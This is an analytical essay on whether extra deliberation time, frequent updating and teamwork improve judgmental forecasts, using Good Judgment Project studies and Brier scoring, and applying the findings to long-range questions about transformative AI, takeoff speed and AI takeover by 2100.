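# Does More Deliberation Improve Long-Range Forecasts of Transformative AI?

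## How forecasts are scored and what deliberation can add

Judgmental forecasting means weighing evidence to put probabilities on future events when no established formula gives the answer. Psychologists study it mainly through forecasting tournaments, where many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score them on the outcomes. The US intelligence community sponsored the best-known tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. In the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, volunteers who spent longer on a question, revised more often and worked in teams forecast more accurately. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, but people now make judgmental forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence on questions that may stay open for most of the century.

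Suppose a forecaster thinks for an hour about whether AI systems will take control of humanity's future by 2100, and writes down 8%. The forecaster could spend another hundred hours reading the technical literature, arguing with people who disagree, or revisiting the question whenever a new AI model appears. Deliberation is the effort a forecaster puts in after the first impression, and the return to deliberation is the gain in accuracy from a further unit of that effort. After a hundred hours the 8% might well have become 3% or 20%, but the change is a gain only if the new number is closer to the truth, and judging that requires a measure of accuracy.

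### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed comparing the probability of each possible outcome with 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, then squaring the differences and adding them up. Over n questions the score is the average:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

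Here fᵢⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome j on question i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 2 the worst possible. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of a yes/no question on which a forecaster says 75% and the event happens. The score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 1.125. For yes/no questions, many writers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so readers need to know which scale was used to interpret a Brier score.

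Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The second term reflects chance and remains even for an ideal forecaster. Someone who rounds a well-founded 75% up to certainty worsens their expected score from 0.375 to 0.5.

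Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier checked this by grouping 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group's probability with how often it rained. A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Even ten such forecasts are weak evidence, since luck alone typically shifts the share that come true by 14 or 15 percentage points.

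Good calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19.

Scoring would be of limited help to the person who wrote down 8%, even in 2100. If no takeover has happened by then, a forecast of 8% scores 0.0128 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0008. The scores differ by about a hundredth of a point on a scale from 0 to 2, but the two forecasts might lead a government to quite different policies.

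### Four sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster lacks information, because of bias, because of noise, or because of chance that no one could have foreseen. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate these with a simple game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Applying Brier's formula to their cases gives the following expected scores:

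| What the forecaster has to go on | Forecast of two heads | Expected Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the knowledge that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.375 |
| The result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| A false belief that heads come up 60% of the time | 36% | 0.399 |
| The result of an unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.5 |

Learning the first toss improves the score from 0.375 to 0.25, so missing information accounts for the difference of 0.125. The false belief about the coin is a bias, an error in a consistent direction, and leads the forecaster to overestimate the chance of two heads round after round. The unrelated toss adds noise, which is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome. This noise raises the score by 0.125, as much as learning the real first toss lowers it, so a forecaster who relies on the unrelated toss does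 worse than one who knew nothing and said 25%. Research can therefore make forecasts worse if it turns up irrelevant information and the forecaster can't tell that it's irrelevant. The best-informed forecaster's remaining 0.25 is due to chance, because the second toss hasn't happened yet.

In the general version of the model, Z* is the sum of all past and future signals that bear on an event, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z is the forecaster's reading of those signals. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. Information is the covariance of Z with Z*, which runs from 0 (no knowledge) to 1 (complete knowledge). Noise is the variance in Z left after subtracting that covariance.

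Calculating averages and variances requires many events. For a single event, Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias "difficult, arguably impossible". If a forecast of 8% for AI takeover is too high, the forecaster may habitually overrate dramatic risks, or may have happened to read an alarming article that morning. The cause can't be identified from the number alone, and the two errors have different remedies.

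### What time, updating and teams can do

Extra time mostly reduces missing information, because the forecaster can find more of the facts that already exist. It can also reduce noise, for instance if the forecaster estimates the same probability in several ways and averages the results. It does less to reduce bias unless the forecaster looks for it, perhaps by asking how often similar events have happened before. A forecaster who doesn't look for bias may spend the hundred hours collecting support for a first impression.

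Updating means changing a stated probability while the question is still open. It is the only kind of effort that can reduce uncertainty due to chance, because the forecaster can wait and look at the second coin once it has landed. On a question about 2100, the equivalent information becomes available only as events happen. A hundred hours of study this month can't supply it, but one hour each year until the deadline, about 74 hours in all, could. The danger is overreaction, since changing the probability with every headline adds noise.

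Teams can fill gaps in their information by pooling what members know, and they can reduce noise through aggregation, which combines many forecasts into one. If n people's forecasts each have independent noise with variance δ, the noise in their average has variance δ/n. But averaging does not reduce a shared bias, so if every member's forecast is ten points too high, the average is also ten points too high. Discussion might expose the bias, but probably only if someone taking part leans the other way.

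Mellers and colleagues list further benefits of teams, including motivation and accountability to demanding standards. They also list drawbacks, including conformity, factionalism and too much weight on what everyone already knows. Forecasts about AI can also be biased by who takes part, and a larger sample of the same kind of people would not fix that. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worried that researchers who answer surveys about the arrival of advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, and so expect it too soon.

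### Feedback and the conditions for skill

None of these efforts guarantees that forecasters will notice their own errors. Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise, since anyone who knew of them and wanted a good score would correct for them. Forecasters usually discover their errors through feedback on how their forecasts turned out, received soon enough to change how they forecast.

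Feedback helps partly by correcting habits. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time can learn to say 70%. With scores on enough questions, organisers can also pick out people who do consistently well, as the Good Judgment Project did when it named its top 2% "superforecasters". Expecting a score also makes forecasters accountable, which gives them a reason to be careful and to report honest probabilities. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out that numerical forecasts are harder to explain away afterwards than vague ones, which makes it easier to keep score. It calls keeping score crucial because people build expertise through the feedback it provides. All three benefits depend on questions that resolve, meaning that the outcome becomes clear and the forecasts can be scored. They also depend on a short enough horizon,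 the time between a forecast and its resolution.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when experience turns into skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the flaws of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often good. They agreed that skill requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players, for example, can learn to recognise favourable bets even though they will lose some of them.

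Kahneman and Klein argue that long-range political forecasting lacks the necessary regularity. They imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody can say how. They conclude that forecasting large historical developments over the long term is impossible. The thought experiment alone supports only the weaker claim that some of history depended on accidents, and doesn't establish how much.

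Their conditions concern intuition, by which they mean the recognition of familiar patterns, so it is unclear how far the conditions apply to deliberation. Explicit reasoning can sometimes work without practice. For example, an astronomer who has never predicted an eclipse can still calculate one from known laws. So a hundred hours spent building a model of AI progress might improve a forecast even where intuition is worthless.

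Models of AI progress need inputs that cannot be derived from any known law. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the more detailed attempts, bases some parameter values on data, but its developers describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Its forecasts therefore still depend on untrained judgement, applied to the model's inputs instead of directly to the forecast.

Forecasters also can't rely on how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on whether the evidence is consistent, regardless of its quality, so evidence that is both redundant and flimsy can make people far too confident. Ten essays that repeat the same argument for or against AI takeover could have this effect. Expertise in a neighbouring subject doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and poor at others. A machine-learning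 researcher may find out within days whether a training method works, but get no comparable feedback about what AI will do to society in thirty years.

### Transformative AI, takeoff and takeover

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also gave more detailed criteria. One is AI that could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers. He accepted that even these criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as change comparable to the industrial revolution. Two people looking at the same economy in 2040 could disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived, and so about whose forecast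 should score better.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the main dispute is over its speed. Forecasters measure that speed in different ways. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes a definition based on economic growth, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same takeoff may be fast by one definition and slow by another, so two forecasts can appear to disagree when they are about different things.

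Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several things this might involve. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over people, leave them unable to build decent lives, or deprive humanity of its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales calls the last of these disenfranchisement, and it is the outcome most writers on takeover have in mind. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets the threshold at the full disempowerment of humanity. A forecaster who counts a lesser loss of control as takeover should give a higher probability than Carlsmith, even if both expect the same events.

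More careful wording would fix some of this, but both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions would still be missing. The obvious precedents for transformative AI are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, two cases in about ten thousand years. Takeover has no precedent, so no warning sign has a record of coming before one. Forecasters also have just as little opportunity to practise. A forecast of takeover by 2100 can't be shown false until 2100, and if it comes true, there may be nobody able to score it. Questions about takeoff may resolve much sooner, since some forecasters expect the relevant milestones within a decade, but a forecaster who misjudged the speed of takeoff would have no second one to apply the lesson to.

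## Time and updating in the Good Judgment Project

Intelligence analysts often make forecasts too vague to score, and in 2011 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences called for systematic records of their accuracy. As Mellers and colleagues recount, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, responded by holding a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. In earlier work, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked professionals for the probabilities of political events up to five years ahead, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

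Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. According to the organisers' own figures, quoted by AI Impacts, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, which apparently means its Brier scores were lower by those amounts. It also did 25 or 30% better than a prediction market (a system of bets whose prices serve as forecasts). Professional analysts with classified information took part in that market. But the project's official forecasts combined many people's answers, so these margins don't show how much any one volunteer gained by working harder. The researchers had to compare the volunteers with each other to learn that.

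### What went with accuracy

Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. IARPA chose the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within about eight weeks. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, averaging 121 each, and could change a forecast until the question closed. The project paid them the same whatever their accuracy, but it published leaderboards and recalculated everyone's scores each time a question closed. The volunteers therefore had the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skill requires.

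The forecasters did well by the standards of the field, with an average Brier score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Differences between forecasters also lasted. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174 questions, whereas the gap would have closed if early success had been mostly luck.

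The researchers then looked for behaviours that went with accuracy. They first standardised the scores within each question so that volunteers who chose easy questions would not look better than those who chose hard ones. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts. Scores had a correlation of −0.49 with updating, measured as the number of forecasts a person made per question, and −0.30 with the time they spent on a question before forecasting, so people who did more of either tended to be more accurate. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in scores associated with each, about 24% for updating and 9% for time. The number of questions a person attempted made no clear difference.

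These figures overlap, because someone who spends longer on a question may also update more, or may be cleverer. Mellers and colleagues therefore ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor adds when the others stay fixed. It included intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and team membership. The weight for updating was −0.45, barely smaller than the simple correlation. A volunteer one standard deviation above average in updating would be expected to score 0.45 standard deviations better than an otherwise similar volunteer with average updating. One standard deviation above average was only about 2.4 forecasts per question, compared with an average of 1.58.

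The weight for time was only −0.13, less than half the simple correlation, probably in large part because people in teams both spent longer and forecast better. The remaining −0.13 is also hard to interpret in practice. The researchers recorded time only in the second season, and the paper gives the average in seconds in one place and in minutes in another. People who took longer did somewhat better, but we can't work out how much an extra ten minutes helped.

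### First forecasts and later ones

Mellers and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only each volunteer's first forecast on each question. The effect of updating vanished, but the other associations, including the one with deliberation time, remained strong. When they used only the last forecasts, the effect of updating grew. So frequent updaters started out no better than other volunteers, and became better because they revised their forecasts when more was known.

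One question, released on 8 November 2011, was whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. In November, a forecaster had to judge how well the regime would withstand an uprising. By the last week of January, knowing that Assad was still in office was nearly enough to answer the question. Someone who answered only once, in November, could not use that later information to improve their score.

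In *Small steps to accuracy*, a later study of the same tournament, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) estimated that forecasts improved by about 0.73 standard deviations between the opening of a question and its close. At any given point in that period, a person's second or third forecast was only about 0.01 standard deviations better than the one before. People who tended to update often still had an edge of about 0.1, but this was small compared with the benefit of forecasting late.

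Forecasters could also improve their forecasts on many of the questions just by lowering the probability of an event as its deadline approached. Timing mattered to 92% of the questions, typically because they were about whether something would happen by a certain date. Where there was a clear status quo, it held 77% of the time. If a forecaster gives an 8% chance of a coup within 110 days, with the risk spread evenly over the period, and there has been no coup after 55 days, the chance of one in the remaining 55 days is about 4%. An 8% chance of AI takeover by 2100, spread just as evenly, falls only to 7.9% after a year without one.

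The passing of time only partly explained the link between updating and accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues separated the questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, and found that updating was associated with accuracy about as strongly on the remaining questions, although that estimate was less certain. Frequent updaters also clicked on more news links and logged in more often, so they were probably learning from events as well as adjusting for the passing of time.

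Tournament forecasters who updated their predictions gained most from the later part of each question, when the answer was becoming clear. This is discouraging for a question about AI takeover by 2100, because that part may be many decades away and little decisive news will arrive before then. A forecaster who revises the probability every week this year is in much the same position as a tournament volunteer on the first day of a question. Some of the news will still be informative, since a new model's abilities are evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

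Deliberation time looks more promising, because it was already linked to accuracy in the first forecast. On a question about whether a particular leader will fall, a forecaster might spend an extra half hour counting how often leaders in similar trouble have fallen within a few months. There are no such cases to count for AI takeover. Mellers and colleagues found that the same factors generally predicted accuracy on short, medium and long questions, so there was no obvious sign that the association weakened over longer horizons. But their longest question was open for less than 14 months.

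### Frequent updates and small ones

People who update a forecast equally often can differ in how much they change it each time. Atanasov and colleagues measured the frequency and size of updates separately, using more than 400,000 forecasts from all four seasons. Their main analysis covers 515 volunteers who worked alone and changed their forecasts on at least ten questions.

They used three measures. Frequency is the number of different forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first. Confirmation is the share of forecasts in which the person re-enters the number already there. Magnitude is the average size of the changes:

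Magnitude = (1/Q) Σ_q [1/(I − 1)] Σᵢ |pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁|

Q is the number of questions, I is the number of forecasts on question q, and pᵢ is the i-th forecast. The inner sum starts from the second forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, confirms it, moves to 45% and then drops to 9%. The frequency is 3, one forecast in four is a confirmation, and the magnitude is the average of 20 and 36, or 28 percentage points.

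To avoid finding patterns that were only luck, the researchers split each person's questions into two random halves, measured updating in one half and accuracy in the other, and repeated this 50 times. People who updated often, in small steps, and rarely confirmed their earlier forecasts were the most accurate. The table divides the volunteers at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median magnitude (19 points).

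| Updating habit | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Discrimination measures how well a person's forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, so higher is better. Within rounding, each Brier score equals 0.583 plus the calibration error minus the discrimination. The 0.583 is a constant that reflects how uncertain the questions were. Among people who made small changes, the frequent updaters scored about 0.10 better than the infrequent ones. Roughly nine tenths of that difference came from discrimination, which is what we'd expect if the frequent updaters had more information.

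How often forecasters updated had no relation to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones, which agrees with the check by Mellers and colleagues. Small updates were associated mainly with accurate first forecasts, so the people who made them had less to correct.

Atanasov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether anyone could improve by deliberately taking smaller steps. They replayed each person's forecasts with every change scaled to between 70% and 130% of its actual size. The forecaster who went from 25% to 45% and then 9% would have gone from 25% to 39% and then 13.8% at 70%, or to 51% and then 4.2% at 130%. They then scored the last forecast in each version.

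Making the volunteers' changes smaller reduced accuracy by up to 4%. Making them 20 to 30% larger improved it by only about 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. By this test the volunteers reacted slightly too little to news, although a different test, based on the total movement in each person's forecasts, suggested that on average they moved too much. The gain from rescaling was much smaller than the difference between people who made small changes, whose average score in the simulation's baseline was 0.22, and those who made large ones, who averaged 0.29.

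Small updates are a sign of skill, but imitating them won't make anyone more skilful. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that updating patterns could help identify good forecasters where no scores are available, and mention disruptive technologies as a case where questions resolve only in the distant future. This might work for people whose updating habits are already known from questions that resolve soon. Judging people on a long-range question alone seems risky, because someone who moves from 8% to 7% after a year of reading might have started with a good estimate or might be stubborn.

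The study also shows that some kinds of effort did not improve accuracy. People who made small changes to their forecasts did no more visible work than others, but they scored higher on reasoning tests. People who often confirmed their existing forecasts logged in more but were less accurate. Returning to a question seems to have helped only when the person found a reason to change the answer.

### Did the effort cause the accuracy?

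The volunteers chose how long to think and how often to revise, and those who chose to do more may have been better forecasters anyway. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that intelligent and knowledgeable people may have enjoyed the task more and so put more effort into it, and that people in teams may have worked harder for the sake of the group.

Updating frequency looks especially like a fixed trait. When Atanasov and colleagues compared the two halves of each person's questions, the correlation was 0.98 for updating frequency and 0.75 for accuracy. This consistency makes it difficult to separate the effect of updating from the effect of being the sort of person who updates often. If frequent updaters were simply more able, their first forecasts should have been better too, but they weren't. Their advantage appeared only once they had started to update, so it is reasonable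 to think that updating caused much of it.

There's no such check for deliberation time. The link between time and accuracy was already present in the first forecasts, which could be because thinking for longer improves forecasts or because keen and careful people both think for longer and forecast better. Differences in ability probably don't explain the link, since time had almost no correlation with scores on the tests of intelligence or political knowledge, but differences in motivation could. The link between time and first forecasts is the result most relevant to long-range forecasting, but the evidence that it is causal is weaker than it is for updating.

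The tournament assigned people to teams at random, which was the closest it came to experimentally varying the time spent on questions. Team members spent longer on questions, and in Mellers and colleagues' statistical model, the extra time accounted for part of the teams' advantage. But team members also shared articles and argued about the evidence, so we can't attribute their advantage to time alone. Neither of these studies ran a cleaner experiment, which would randomly give forecasters either ten minutes or ten hours on a question and then compare their first forecasts.

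The correlations compare people who habitually took longer with people who took less time. Even if the effect is causal, they don't show how much the same person would gain from a second hour, let alone a hundredth, which may be what the person with the 8% forecast needs to know.

### More information and more confidence

Psychologists have run experiments on a closely related variable, the amount of information a person has. Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described one with eight expert horse-race handicappers. Each expert chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want from a list of 88 about the horses' past performances, then judged races with each amount.

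*Additional information*, a later account of the experiment, reports that with five facts, the experts picked the winner in 17% of races, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten horses. They expected to be right 19% of the time, so their confidence was about right. With 40 facts, they still picked the winner in 17% of races but expected to do so in more than 30%. Two of the eight experts improved with more information, and three got worse.

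Slovic also had the experts judge some races twice. The more facts they had, the more their second ranking differed from their first. Their accuracy may have stayed flat because they used the additional facts too inconsistently to benefit from any useful information in them.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) similarly found in three studies that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one study, college football experts predicted the results of games without knowing which teams were playing (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues think people fail to allow for their limited ability to use what they learn. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans even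 earned less money when they knew the teams' names, though they believed the names helped them.

Intelligence agencies had reason to be interested in this. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, questioned the assumption that analysts go wrong mainly because they lack information. It noted that the agencies spent heavily on collecting intelligence and comparatively little on understanding how analysts reach their judgements.

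In the tournament, unlike in these experiments, people who followed the news more closely did better. I think the difference is mostly due to the kind of information. A tournament volunteer who came back after two months could learn things that nobody had known at the start. The handicappers' extra facts were all about past races, and the handicappers had already chosen the five they considered most useful. The volunteers also saw their scores regularly, so they could discover that some kinds of news weren't helping.

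A forecaster who spends a hundred hours reading about AI takeover is in some ways like the handicappers. Almost all of the reading will be about the past and present, and the forecaster will get no score showing which parts were useful. But the handicappers were already experts when they started. Someone who knows nothing about AI could well gain from the first ten hours, and the experiments give little reason to doubt this. They do suggest a risk that another ninety hours will make the forecaster more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

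### Diminishing returns

Atanasov and colleagues repeated their analysis for 175 superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample. The link between update frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker for this group, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers suggest that further updates may bring diminishing returns and, at high frequencies, might even reduce accuracy. This evidence is weak because the sample was smaller and the superforecasters also worked in teams.

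In the main sample, the predicted gain from each additional forecast shrinks as forecasters update more often. For an untrained but otherwise average forecaster, going from 1.1 to 1.7 forecasts per question improves the predicted Brier score from 0.39 to 0.36. Improving it to 0.33 requires going from 1.7 to 2.8, which is nearly twice as many extra forecasts. But the researchers used the logarithm of frequency, because a few people updated far more than everyone else. This choice assumes diminishing returns, so the figures are compatible with them but don't test for them.

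Mellers and colleagues likewise used the logarithm of deliberation time, to keep a few very long times from dominating the results. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm, each doubling of time brings the same gain, so going from ten hours to a hundred improves a forecast only as much as going from one hour to ten. Neither study tested whether that pattern holds over such a range or whether the gains stop at some point.

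## Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The evidence on teams is stronger than the evidence on time and updating, because the Good Judgment Project's organisers randomly assigned forecasters to teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported the results of the first two seasons, from September 2011 to April 2013.

Psychologists had reasons to expect teams to do badly. Discussion can encourage conformity, and *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier review in which groups were more prone to bias than individuals in most experiments.

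### How the experiment worked

In the first season, the organisers assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine conditions, combining three ways of working with three levels of training. Some worked alone. Others worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. The rest joined teams of up to 25, with a website where members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's. Team members still entered their own forecasts, and the scores below are averages across these individual forecasts, not scores for a joint forecast.

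Some volunteers in each group had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes on one of two online courses. Scenario training taught people to imagine a wider range of futures and to avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence. The organisers also taught team members to insist on good evidence and to criticise constructively, so the results may not apply to teams without that preparation.

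For the second season, the organisers kept probability training but dropped scenario training and the condition in which people saw the crowd's forecasts. They limited ordinary teams to 15 members and put the 60 best forecasters from the first season, about the top 2%, into five elite teams of 12. These 60 people were the first superforecasters. Some people in the new untrained group had taken scenario training the year before, which probably made training look less useful than it was.

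### Early and late forecasts

Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts made at different stages of a question, using only questions that stayed open for at least a month. The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2. "Trained" forecasters received probability training.

| When people forecast | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | Team, untrained | Team, trained | Superforecasters |
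|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first week | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 | – |
| Year 1, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | – |
| Year 1, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 | – |
| Year 2, first week | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Year 2, middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, last week | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Team members did better than people working alone at every stage, but much of their advantage came late. In Year 2, the gap grew from 0.02 in the first week to 0.08 in the last among trained forecasters, and from 0.08 to 0.10 among untrained ones. Averaged over both years and all kinds of training, including scenario training, the gap roughly doubled from 0.04 to 0.08.

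In Year 1, team discussion seems to have added little to seeing the crowd's forecasts at first, but more later on. In the first week, untrained people who saw the crowd's forecasts scored 0.42, the same as untrained team members. Among people with probability training, those who saw the crowd's forecasts scored 0.36 and team members scored 0.35 (lower is better). By the last week, team members were ahead by 0.08 without training and 0.04 with it.

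A question about AI takeover by 2100 most resembles the first-week rows, though those forecasts were easier because the answer was often only about three months away. Even over such short periods, people who gave a forecast of 100% in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

The advantage may have grown because teams shared news as it came in, which won't help much with a question about 2100. Or teams may have needed more than a week to discuss the question properly, in which case a team that spends months on AI takeover could do better than the first-week rows suggest. The table can't separate these explanations, because teams had more time for discussion over the same period that more news came in.

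### Did teams improve judgement or timing?

Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so someone could look skilled by picking easy questions and forecasting just before they closed. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two seasons with a model that allowed for both choices, to see whether teams and training still improved forecasting ability. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, calls these choices question selection and timing.

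Hauenstein and colleagues used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for tests. If students chose which exam questions to answer, their raw marks would be misleading, because a student with 90% might have answered only the easy ones. An item response model estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, so it can compare people who answered different questions. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, which also applies the method to tournament forecasts, recommends such models for comparing people who forecast at different times as well.

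In the best-fitting models, the effects of teamwork and training on ability shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. The researchers also found that traits related to strategic answering could distinguish superforecasters from other people, which makes it hard to tell why the superforecasters succeeded.

Mellers and her colleagues had dealt with part of this objection in 2014. Their main scores already adjusted for people choosing easy questions. They also repeated their analysis with controls for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. Teamwork and probability training were still associated with better scores in both years. But these controls don't account for when people made their later forecasts. Suppose Ann and Ben both start on day 5 of a 100-day question and forecast twice, but Ann updates on day 10 and Ben on day 95. The controls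 treat them as identical, though Ben had far more information when he updated.

Mellers rejects the reanalysis on different grounds, arguing that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are skills that accurate forecasters need, so it is wrong to subtract their effects. Her argument has some merit. The organisers assigned people to teams at random, so if team members chose questions and timed forecasts better, teamwork probably caused the improvement. Team members did attempt fewer questions than people working alone. Controlling for behaviour that teamwork changed can hide some of its benefit.

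For long-range forecasting, though, the ability that Hauenstein and colleagues tried to isolate is the one that matters. A government that wants the probability of AI takeover by 2100 can't switch to an easier question or wait until the deadline is near. If teams did better mainly because of which questions they answered and when, that advantage won't carry over to long-range forecasts.

The first-week scores are some evidence that teams also improved judgement, since everyone in those rows forecast early and team members still did better. But the scores are not adjusted for which questions people chose. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone would forecast the same questions over the same period, which would be a much better test.

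### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues used their model of bias, information and noise to study how teams and training improved scores. They analyzed yes/no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, mainly using forecasts 30 days before the outcome. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. A positive bias therefore meant expecting too much change.

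The three sources of error interact, which makes it tricky to divide the credit for an improvement among them. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 0% or 100% at random, on questions where both outcomes are equally likely, scores 0.5 on the scale from 0 (best) to 1 that Satopää and colleagues use throughout. Giving this person perfect information doesn't change the score while the noise remains, because their answers are still random. Removing the noise then takes the score from 0.5 to 0. If the noise is removed first, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.25, since the person now says 50% every time, and the information then takes it from 0.25 to 0. The researchers average over all the possible orders, which here credits noise reduction with 0.375 and information with 0.125.

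Applied to the tournament, the method gives the following reductions, as percentages of the comparison group's score:

| Comparison | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
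| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The percentages are approximate. For example, trained people's actual scores improved from 0.19 alone to 0.14 in teams, a larger improvement than the sum of the model's contributions.

Noise reduction contributed most in every comparison. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to correct biases and had expected teams to help by pooling information. They suspect that training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean. A 95% forecast implies odds of 19 to 1, compared with only 9 to 1 for 90%, and people who know this may choose their numbers more consistently. Team members may also have avoided wild forecasts for fear of looking foolish, since they could see each other's forecasts.

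Both explanations could apply to long-range questions. Someone who hesitates between 3% and 8% for AI takeover can learn that these are odds of about 32 to 1 and 12 to 1 against, and teammates can ask why a forecast has jumped since last month. A training course that took less than an hour had modest but lasting benefits, which Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) put at 6% to 11% a year in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that forecasters were overconfident by 3% overall but by only 1% when they had both training and a team.

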